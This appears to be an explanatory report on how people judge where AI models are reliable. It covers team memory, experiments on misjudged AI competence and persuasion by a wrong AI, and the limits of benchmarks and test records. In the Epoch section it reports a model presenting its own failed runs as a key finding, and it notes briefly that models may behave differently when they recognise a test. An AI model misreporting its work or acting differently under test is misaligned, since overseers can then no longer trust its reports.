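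These are one-time reports by individual students, and critical thinking was measured with a single yes-or-no question and a follow-up about how they had done it. A different result is more informative about how to study maps of competence. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues had asked 319 knowledge workers about specific tasks they did with AI, and found that confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, while confidence in one's own judgment of its output was associated with more. Akgun and Toker asked students about their confidence in general, and the answers merged into one factor. They suggest that the general wording caused this. If so, a questionnaire about "the AI" as a whole will miss the distinctions between tasks that an overseer most needs. Both studies also recorded what people believed without testing whether they were right.

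### Do people stop asking one another?

The lawyers keep their directories current by asking one another questions. If Shah asks the model instead of Weber, Shah and Weber learn nothing about each other. Over time, a team that takes its questions to an AI could lose track of its members' expertise, including who can check the AI.

Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *When AI Joins the Team!*, a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI tools, and found the opposite pattern. People who used AI more when they needed expertise also consulted their colleagues more, and those who consulted colleagues more reported fewer problems such as knowledge held by only one or two people. For coordinating work, AI use was associated with better communication but not with more or less frequent contact.

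This is somewhat reassuring, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether AI use increased consultation. People who ask many questions may ask both colleagues and AI. The survey also included no teams without AI and no measurements from before the tools arrived. Meske and colleagues report that their interviewees often approached AI before people, which suggests that AI does replace some conversations with colleagues. Some interviewees had also moved from search engines to AI, so part of what AI replaces may be web searches that never taught anyone about a colleague. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same teams as they adopt AI. They would need to record what people ask one another as well as how often, because colleagues could talk just as much as before and never mention where the model goes wrong.

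### Member or external store?

Wegner distinguished memory that people hold for one another from external memory, such as a diary or filing cabinet, for which a person remembers only where to find the information. Researchers disagree about which describes an AI.

Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* that an AI can be a member. Their main example is MAX, an app that coached asthma patients aged 10 to 15 and coordinated them with their families and health professionals. MAX handled 15,078 of 15,152 conversational turns with patients. It recorded which relative was supporting each child and texted that person when the child needed help with a task. The researchers behind the app also examined software that detected coughs at night and could tell apart people sleeping in the same room. Besides storing what people put into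 it, a system like this produces information that nobody on the team had and gets it to the person who needs it.

Hopf and colleagues propose that people treat an AI as a store when it can't handle the whole of a complex task, and as a member when it does the task at least as well as a person. Health professionals used MAX as a store when they looked up their own notes. But people can decide only from how capable they think the AI is, so a team that misjudges its abilities would treat it as a member for the wrong tasks. The proposal also rests on case studies of one platform, whose designers gave MAX a name, a role and jokes to make it seem human.

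On the other side, membership in a transactive memory system is mutual. Weber keeps track of what Shah knows and will take over a subject if asked, while a typical chatbot does neither. Annunziata and colleagues left credibility out of their survey for a related reason, as they regard it as a judgment people make about human teammates and see trust in AI as something else. Users also seem to distinguish AI from human teammates. Zercher and colleagues introduced Alex as part of the team, but participants saw it more as a tool, and Meske and colleagues' interviewees called their AI an assistant or a service provider. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, also considers it an open question whether human-AI teams can develop transactive memory at all.

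AI models are usually compared to search engines. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found in 2011 that people tended to remember where to find information online instead of the information itself. Hopf and colleagues take this as a step towards membership, but the finding fits an external store just as well. Search engines are also a poor guide to a generative model's errors. A diary returns the words its owner wrote, and a search engine leads to pages that a reader can inspect. A generative model composes a new answer each time, so people can know where to ask without knowing whether the answer will be right.

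A team that treats its AI as a member has reason to discuss what the AI is good at, as it would with a new colleague. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (2026), Shaikh and Eppich recommend that training exercises for clinicians begin with a briefing on the AI's role, scope and known limits. They also warn that information held by an AI may never come up if nobody knows to ask for it. The danger of treating the AI as a member is that people will trust it without checking, as they do a senior colleague.

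If the team treats the AI as a store of information, a person clearly remains responsible for every answer taken from it. But if the team's directory lists only people, there may be no shared record of where the model fails, and what each overseer has noticed will stay private. For oversight, the lawyers can combine both views by listing the model in their shared directory, task by task, with a person's name beside each entry, such as "citations of German rulings, model often wrong, Novak checks".

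## Why do people misjudge where an AI is reliable?

An entry such as "citations of German rulings, model often wrong" helps the lawyers only if it is true, but they have to write it after seeing just some of the model's answers. Experiments have found that people make errors of generalisation, where they carry a conclusion over to tasks where it doesn't hold, and errors of updating, where they change their beliefs too little or too much in response to new evidence. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the results are worth reading as findings about people.

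### Expecting one general skill

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 participants to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many a partner had got right. The partner was another person for some participants and an AI for others. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so that a difference in the estimates would reflect what people expect of AI rather than how well it did.

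A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On a 12-point scale, they rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves on average, and a human partner only 0.8 points above. The rest saw both true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than human partners who had done equally well.

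For an overseer, mistakes about particular topics matter more than a general overestimate. Participants noticed that their partners were better at some topics than at others. But they expected an AI's scores to be much more correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were about the same. When participants with a less accurate AI partner found that they had overrated it, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low. After 16 sets, their estimates for the four topics were still too close to the overall average, so their resolution was poor.

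Some of this caution was reasonable. Before their last estimate for cities, participants had seen the partner's results on only three sets about cities, or 36 questions. If a partner gets about half of the questions right, luck alone will often move the score by eight percentage points or more. With so little evidence, it makes sense to pull the estimate for one topic towards the average for all topics. But participants had the same amount of evidence about human partners, so the small sample can't explain why they expected an AI's skills to be more uniform than a person's.

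The participants were online workers doing one kind of task, and Kelly and colleagues point out that experts who use an AI regularly might judge it differently. If the lawyers did make the same mistake, they would check the English summaries too much after a run of bad German ones, and the German summaries too little after a run of good English ones.

### How a better model can do worse

People also generalise from single answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked whether that changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two widely used tests of language models.

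When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. That is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which ones would change people's minds, then asked mostly about those. The full set of judgments therefore exaggerates how often a single answer changes a belief. The small model's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. On random pairs, the predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

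People can misjudge an AI when two questions look related to them but the model's success on one doesn't predict its success on the other. In one example, a model correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the possible effects of such mistakes with two hypothetical models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question.

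| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right |

A user tries Model A, learns that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only arithmetic questions. The same user sees Model B solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it every kind of math question. Suppose there are three kinds, with 100 questions of each. Model A answers all 100 of its questions correctly, while Model B answers 200 of its 300 correctly.

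Model B has still produced twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how serious a mistake is. Under the payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, which were 4 cents gained for a correct answer and 16 cents lost for a wrong one, the user would gain $4 with Model A and lose $8 with Model B.

More formally, a model's performance in use is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

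where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the work that question x makes up once people have decided what to give the model. An ordinary test fixes those shares in advance, so a model that is better on every question always scores at least as well. When people choose the questions, a new model changes h as well as t, and the change in h can outweigh the improvement in t.

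The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real models. They predicted what people would believe about each model and scored how well those beliefs matched its answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when a missed opportunity counted as much as a mistake, but lowest when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly.

That last result is weaker evidence than the calculus example might suggest. The scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they were based on predicted beliefs rather than real users' choices. At that threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, regardless of how many there are. A model that is seldom wrong could therefore score badly and still do less harm than a higher-scoring model that is wrong more often.

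### Judging AI by what people find hard

It is reasonable to assume that a person who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, but the same assumption may not hold for an AI model. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people generally judge AI as if it were a person, and call this habit "human projection".

In their theory, people think of an agent as having a single level of ability, and of each task as having a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use similar models to mark standardised tests. People then estimate how difficult a task is for an AI partly from how difficult it is for humans:

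perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 would judge the AI entirely by human standards.

It follows that failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones should make the strongest impression. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak agent gets 80% and 20% right. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the agent is strong after one answer:

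| Problem | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 9% |
| Hard | 75% | 33% |

This is a good way to judge people, but it can mislead with AI because problems that are easy for people may not be easy for a model. To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults answered about two-thirds of them correctly, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems however hard they were for people, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

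People still used human difficulty to predict how ChatGPT would do, but less than they did when predicting how a person would do. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their prediction by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. They also lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. The weaker projection onto AI fits another of Kelly and colleagues' findings. People who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions expected a human partner to have done badly too, but hardly lowered their estimate for an AI.

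The habit could lead people to use an AI for everything or nothing, because if it beats humans at one kind of task, they will conclude that it is more able and must be better at the rest. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was therefore to give only the hard problems to the AI.

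The researchers gave the AI a name and a human manner for half of the participants, and presented it as a "black box" to the others. At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the second group. Only 55% of the first group chose the best plan, compared with 73% of the second. Making an AI seem more human may encourage people to judge it by human standards.

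Many participants could also have missed the difference between the human and the AI without projecting anything, because they saw so few attempts. A participant who divided the 30 easy problems evenly would see 15 human attempts and 15 by the AI. With so few, chance typically changes the gap between the two by about 16 percentage points, which is more than the true gap of 12. The small number of attempts doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of participants, though, because the experimenters assigned people to them at random.

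Projection can also make people reject an AI that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes made by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that parents usually rated as very useful. Each mistake was an answer to the wrong question. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where in the car to install it. Others were stranger, such as an answer about baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but those who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust. Afterwards, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. Few people in either group went on to use it.

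### When easy mistakes made little difference

A later experiment did not find the effect on use that this theory predicts. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, it was in people's financial interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

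Seeing more errors led people to bid less, with average bids of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true difference could still be around three cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered bids.

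This result may differ from the earlier findings because participants could see the pattern in the AI's errors more clearly. Anthis and colleagues distinguish this clarity from whether the errors match what people expect. Calculators are nothing like humans, but people readily rely on them because everyone knows what they can do. Participants in this experiment saw ten results with an obvious pattern, followed by a summary, whereas those in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment saw a single result and had little to judge by except their ideas about difficulty.

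Measuring reliance through bids may also have hidden an effect. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so their bids partly reflected confidence in themselves. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might also bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. When participants instead rated how useful they expected AI to be, errors on simple diagrams did lower their ratings significantly more than errors on complex ones.

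People may also have become used to AI making strange mistakes. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, the researchers found that those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. More frequent readers and viewers showed no such difference. This exploratory result came from one subgroup, so it needs repeating. But Dreyfuss and Raux tested their mathematics problems on ChatGPT in 2023, when far fewer people had much experience with AI.

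Most plausibly, people who have seen little of a model judge its reliability on a task by how hard the task is for humans, and they do this less once they can see a clear pattern in the model's performance. To test this, researchers would have to vary how easy the pattern is to notice, as Anthis and colleagues propose.

The bids also changed surprisingly little. If the tool had kept working as well as it did in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six cents. Dislike of risk and doubts about writing good instructions could explain part of this, but so could bidders being slow to update their beliefs about the tool.

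### How far should a belief move?

Suppose Shah believes that the model gets 90% of English lease summaries right, then checks three and finds that all of them are wrong. A standard rule for revising such a belief is

new belief = (S·p + successes) / (S + trials)

where p is the old belief and S is the number of observations it is worth. If S is 10, Shah treats the 90% as if it came from ten earlier summaries, nine of them right. After three failures, the new belief should be (10 × 0.9 + 0) / (10 + 3) = 9/13, or about 0.69.

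How far Shah's belief should fall after three failures depends heavily on S. It should fall to 0.36 if it was little more than a first impression, worth two observations, but only to 0.87 if it rested on 100 checked summaries. Someone who hardly reacts to three failures may be stubborn or may have seen a lot of good work. One way to tell is to ask people in advance what they would believe after a single success or failure. A person who would go from 0.90 to 0.82 after one failure has an S of about 10, because 9 successes in 11 observations is about 0.82.

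*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared this rule with what people reported in an earlier experiment. Its 240 participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On each trial, they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The experimenters had asked them beforehand how a single success or failure would change these beliefs, and used the answers to estimate S where they could. In many other cases, they assumed S was 10.

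Across the 7,200 trials, the average slope was 0.494, so reported beliefs moved about half as far as the rule required. At that rate, Shah's belief would fall from 90% to about 80% instead of 69%. But few people consistently moved halfway. In 67.3% of trials, the reported belief did not move at all. When it did move, the slope was 0.949, very close to the rule.

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, since the higher slope comes from selecting only the reports that changed. They also warn that a person's belief may change even when their report doesn't, because they may round to the nearest ten, ignore small changes, or get tired of adjusting the slider.

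The rule gives a reason to take this warning seriously. If Shah starts at 90% with an S of 10, one success should raise the belief only to 90.9%, and few people would move a slider for that. One failure should lower it to 82%, which is more noticeable. In the data, people were indeed more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

But rounding is unlikely to explain everything. Some participants never changed a report within any of the three tasks, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. Like the other participants, they started a task with beliefs about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy. By the end, they were still about 30 points away, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21. Scores for AI literacy and for willingness to trust automation did not predict whose reports would not change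 during a task.

A person can also adjust a belief by the right amount but apply the change to too many kinds of work. If all three bad summaries were of leases with unusual break clauses, Shah should lower the estimate for those leases, not for English leases in general. But narrower categories have fewer observations in each, so a person who judges them separately will learn about each one more slowly. A model update makes this harder still, because earlier observations may no longer apply.

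### When a few errors do lasting damage

People don't always react too little. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated level of confidence. They decided whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. The questions were about fictional matters, so nobody could look up the answers. One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more ordinary answers.

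Those five errors lowered the group's later bets to about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary answers, and the bets did not recover by the end. The group also earned less, 4.0 cents per question compared with 5.2.

The updating rule suggests that this reaction lasted too long. Outside the five errors, the AI was right 70% of the time. Someone who began by expecting that accuracy, with an S of 10, should have lowered their estimate to 56% after the five errors and raised it to about 65% by the end. However, bets are only an indirect measure of beliefs, and participants had no way to know that the bad run was over.

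The distrust also spread to work unrelated to the errors. In another version, the AI answered questions about mathematics and trivia, and all its confident errors were in one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. People did learn that the AI was worse at one kind, but they generalised too far when they updated their trust in it.

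These bets changed much more than most of the reports that Biswas and colleagues studied. The bettors saw errors that came in a row, cost them money, and contradicted the AI's stated confidence, and any of these could explain the difference. An overseer may overlook scattered mistakes in routine work for months, then distrust the model on every task after a single week of embarrassing errors.

### Advice from a model that is always wrong

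In both experiments, people found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

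In the third of four experiments, 420 students got advice from an AI. For some students the AI was right on all of the first four questions, and for the others it was wrong on all four. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the AI, and others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many of those who talked with it gave up their correct answer.

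| The AI's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much harder for the unreliable AI to persuade. With experience alone and no such feedback, students gave in to the unreliable AI about as often as to the reliable one (the difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant).

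Even feedback only partly protected people when they were less sure of themselves. In the first experiment, students had little confidence on the fifth question. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row, with the correct answer shown each time, still persuaded 61% of them.

People without feedback had some sense that something was wrong. On the early questions, where they felt confident, they were less likely to accept false claims than true ones. In the second experiment, students without feedback also estimated that an AI that was always wrong made more mistakes than one that was always right. But again, this belief did not carry over into how much they relied on the AI. On the last question, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 89% of the time and the always-right AI 90%.

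People's trust in the AI was high from the first conversation, before it had a track record. When people received feedback, their trust fell after the AI was wrong. The high initial trust fits the overestimates that Kelly and colleagues found in people who had received no feedback. It also seems partly specific to AI. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The arguments also mattered. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students on the last question, compared with 17% for one-line hints.

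The setup was artificial in ways that probably increased the effect. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, instructed the AI to argue as persuasively as possible, and allowed it to make false claims. Nobody would knowingly use a model that is always wrong, and with only two possible answers, anyone who noticed could choose the other one. But people probably need feedback to judge ordinary models too. If the lawyers accept a summary and never learn whether it was correct, another year of using the model will make them more familiar with it but no better at judging where it is reliable.

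### Which error boundaries can people learn?

Even with immediate feedback, people learn some error boundaries more easily than others. Bansal and colleagues studied this with their assembly-line game, because players always found out whether the AI's advice had been right. They looked at three features that might make a boundary hard to learn.

One reason is that the boundary between what an AI gets right and wrong can be complicated. "Wrong on small circles" is a single condition with two parts, size and shape. "Wrong on red squares and on small circles" has two such conditions, and players earned less when they had to learn a boundary like this. Similarly, a medical model might fail for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who noticed only the failures among older patients might conclude that age or blood pressure alone was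 the problem.

The number of features each object has also matters. With three features that have two possible values each, there are 12 possible rules of the "small circles" type. With six such features there are 60, and if the boundary combines two of these rules, the number of possible pairs rises from 66 to 1,770. Players' scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew, even when the boundary was no more complicated.

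The third factor is whether the boundary is consistent. If a model is always wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and right for everyone else, each result supports the same rule. If it is right for 10% of those young patients, a doctor will occasionally see a success and may abandon a rule that is still useful. In the experiments, people learned consistent boundaries better.

One player, for example, took about 45 rounds to learn that the AI was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. After a costly mistake, the player began to reject the AI's advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones, and lost money on those too. Later the player learned to reject the advice on small blue circles, but then mistakenly accepted it on a red one.

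Bansal and colleagues call a rule like "small red circles" over-fitted, because it misses some of the AI's errors. A rule like "all small shapes" would be over-generalised, because it includes cases the AI gets right. When errors matter as much as they did in the game, a person who isn't sure how far a weakness extends should start with the broader rule and narrow it as evidence comes in.

These experiments were small, with 25 online workers in each condition. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) observes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors, so there is little else to compare these results with.

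Real work can also be harder than the game because an overseer, like the doctor without the latest test results, may not see the feature behind a failure. Failures then look random even when they follow a consistent rule. Suppose the lawyers' model makes mistakes whenever a lease comes from a poor scan, but Shah sees only the finished summary. Until someone teaches Shah to look at the scans, more practice can show Shah how often the summaries are wrong but not what causes the mistakes.

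## What can benchmarks, certificates and other credentials tell an overseer?

Overseers have to check many outputs to learn from experience where a model fails, and people often draw the wrong conclusions from the few they see. The property lawyers mostly avoid this problem when they hire a colleague, because an examining body has already tested basic skills such as reading a statute. Credentials for AI could spare overseers some of the same work. The main kinds are benchmark scores, developers' published documents about their models, ability profiles, and outside audits or approvals.

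### What people infer from a medical licence

The exams for a medical licence cover a small sample of medicine. Examiners choose questions that represent the rest, so a candidate who answers most of them correctly probably knows most of what the exam left out. People also assume that a doctor has skills that no written exam measures well. Someone who can interpret an unusual blood test can almost certainly take blood pressure, because doctors learn in a fairly standard order and practise under supervision before they work alone. A competent doctor will also normally be about as competent six months later.

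Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of a model's ability if its training data included the same questions or close copies. Medical students also practise on old exam papers, but they can memorise far less text than a model can. *Measuring what matters*, a review of AI benchmarks from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 38% of the benchmarks it examined reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes memorised answers more likely. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

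A model can have one skill without another that usually goes with it in people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* warns that a model's pass in a medical exam can mislead, because exams are only a small part of what doctors do. Exams are just as limited for human candidates, but their degrees and supervised practice cover much of the rest.

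A model's skills are related, so its score on one benchmark is some guide to its scores on others. The research group Epoch AI relies on this when it combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the index can hide differences that matter to an overseer. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index when it came out, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

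The assumption of slow change fails when a developer replaces a model, and it can fail even when the model stays the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one model's score on the same set of difficult science questions ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the test settings. The effect is larger for agents, whose results also depend on the scaffold, the software that controls the model and gives it tools. A score obtained with the tester's software may therefore not hold in the overseer's.

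### Somebody else's mix of tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so even a flawless one measures an average over the tasks its designers chose. If v_r is the share of the benchmark that falls in region r, and w_r and p_r are the region's share of the work and the model's true reliability, as before, then

benchmark score = Σ v_r p_r

local reliability = Σ w_r p_r

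Suppose a model summarises 98% of English leases and 70% of German ones correctly. On a benchmark with nine English leases for every German one, it would score 95.2%. In a firm where half the leases are German, it would be right 84% of the time. The two results differ only because the mix of leases differs. An overseer could calculate the firm's figure from the separate English and German scores, but couldn't work out those scores from the 95.2% alone.

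Real benchmarks have flaws as well. According to the Oxford review, about half of them test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition. Some also contain faulty questions, and researchers quoted by Stanford University (2025) point out that these can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. In an October 2026 review, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

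Faulty questions don't always change which model looks best. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes Epoch's corrections to its own mathematics benchmark, which raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same. The old scores would probably still have led an overseer to choose a good model, but also to underestimate how often it was right.

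### Same index score, different work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own employees do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Its score was the share of items it met on a list of what Epoch expects from human employees.

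Epoch published another round in November, which Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, but when people graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points higher. A manager at Epoch who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

In October the mismatch had gone the other way. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index by then, but both averaged 65% on the tasks. With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck could move an average by several points, so the 17-point gap is a rough estimate. It was also measured on Epoch's work, and a law firm might find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction.

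The higher score doesn't mean that most of Fable 5.2's work was ready to use, either. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would still send back work that meets 65% of the requirements. A report can meet most of the requirements and still be useless because of one mistake. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

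The same problem affects any score that counts parts of an output. Suppose a lease summary must contain 20 facts, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 36% of its summaries (0.95^20) will be entirely correct. The model's reliability therefore depends on whether the standard applies to each fact or to the whole summary.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* applies the stricter kind of standard to freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Human evaluators pass a project only if the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series as Fable 5.2, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

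Benchmarks can still help a team shortlist models. Models with publicly downloadable weights, which trail the best closed models on benchmarks, also struggled with Epoch's tasks, even the well-defined ones. But the most useful result for Epoch's own overseers was the much narrower finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch therefore removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

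### Ability profiles

An ability profile shows how demanding a task a model can handle on each of several scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). ADeLe rates, from 0 to 5, how much each task requires of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as natural science. Because every task is rated on the same scales, a question from a school exam can be compared with one from an AI benchmark.

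To profile a model, researchers run it on tasks they have already rated. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 of them for Llama-3.1-405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. For each scale, they grouped the tasks by level, calculated the share the model got right at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. A common form of that curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability and k is how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the chance of success is exactly one half, and this is how the method defines ability. Llama's ability in natural science came out at 4.3. It should therefore get about half of the questions right at that level, as long as they demand less than its ability on all the other scales.

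For a 99% chance of success, demand has to be lower than ability by about 4.6/k. With an ability of 4.3, the limit would be level 2 if k were 2 and slightly above level 3 if k were 4, so reading 4.3 as "safe up to level 4" would be badly wrong. An overseer needs the whole curve, or at least the level at which the model meets the standard the work requires.

Profiles have an advantage over judging a task by how hard it is for people, which Dreyfuss and Raux found to be a poor guide to where ChatGPT failed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses ADeLe's 18 scales to compare AI with people, explains that test designers often define a question's difficulty by how a particular group of people does on it. ADeLe's levels instead come from written descriptions of what a task requires, so they stay the same whoever attempts it.

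The ratings can also help predict results on single tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes how researchers use them to train an "assessor", a separate program that estimates the risk of failure before the model answers. If the assessor worked well on its own tasks, a team could check the riskiest work first. But the first version of the scales covers only text. If the lawyers' model makes mistakes because of poor scans, rating the words in the lease won't reveal the problem.

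### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester gives the model 300 leases and finds no errors in its summaries. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

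p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is accurate for large samples but too cautious for very small ones, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred trials without an error support an error rate under about 1%, but only for tasks like the ones in the test. If only five of the 300 leases in a test were German, the evidence about German leases consists of five trials. A model that gets 40% of German summaries wrong could still get those five right, and the tester could then truthfully report a clean record on 300 leases.

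The trials also have to be independent. Testing a model on thirty versions of each of ten leases gives 300 trials, but if the model tends to get all versions of a lease right or all of them wrong, they provide little more evidence than ten trials would. Ten trials without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at 26%. The tester must also recognise errors. A tester who notices only half of them could find none in 300 summaries even if the true error rate were close to 2%.

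### Who does the testing

Most published evidence about a model comes from its developer. Developers often release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes its tests, limitations and risks, and they report more results in their announcements. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. An overseer can conclude that the newer model is faster and better at such tasks but still fails more than a quarter of them. The scores don't show which of the overseer's own tasks it would fail.

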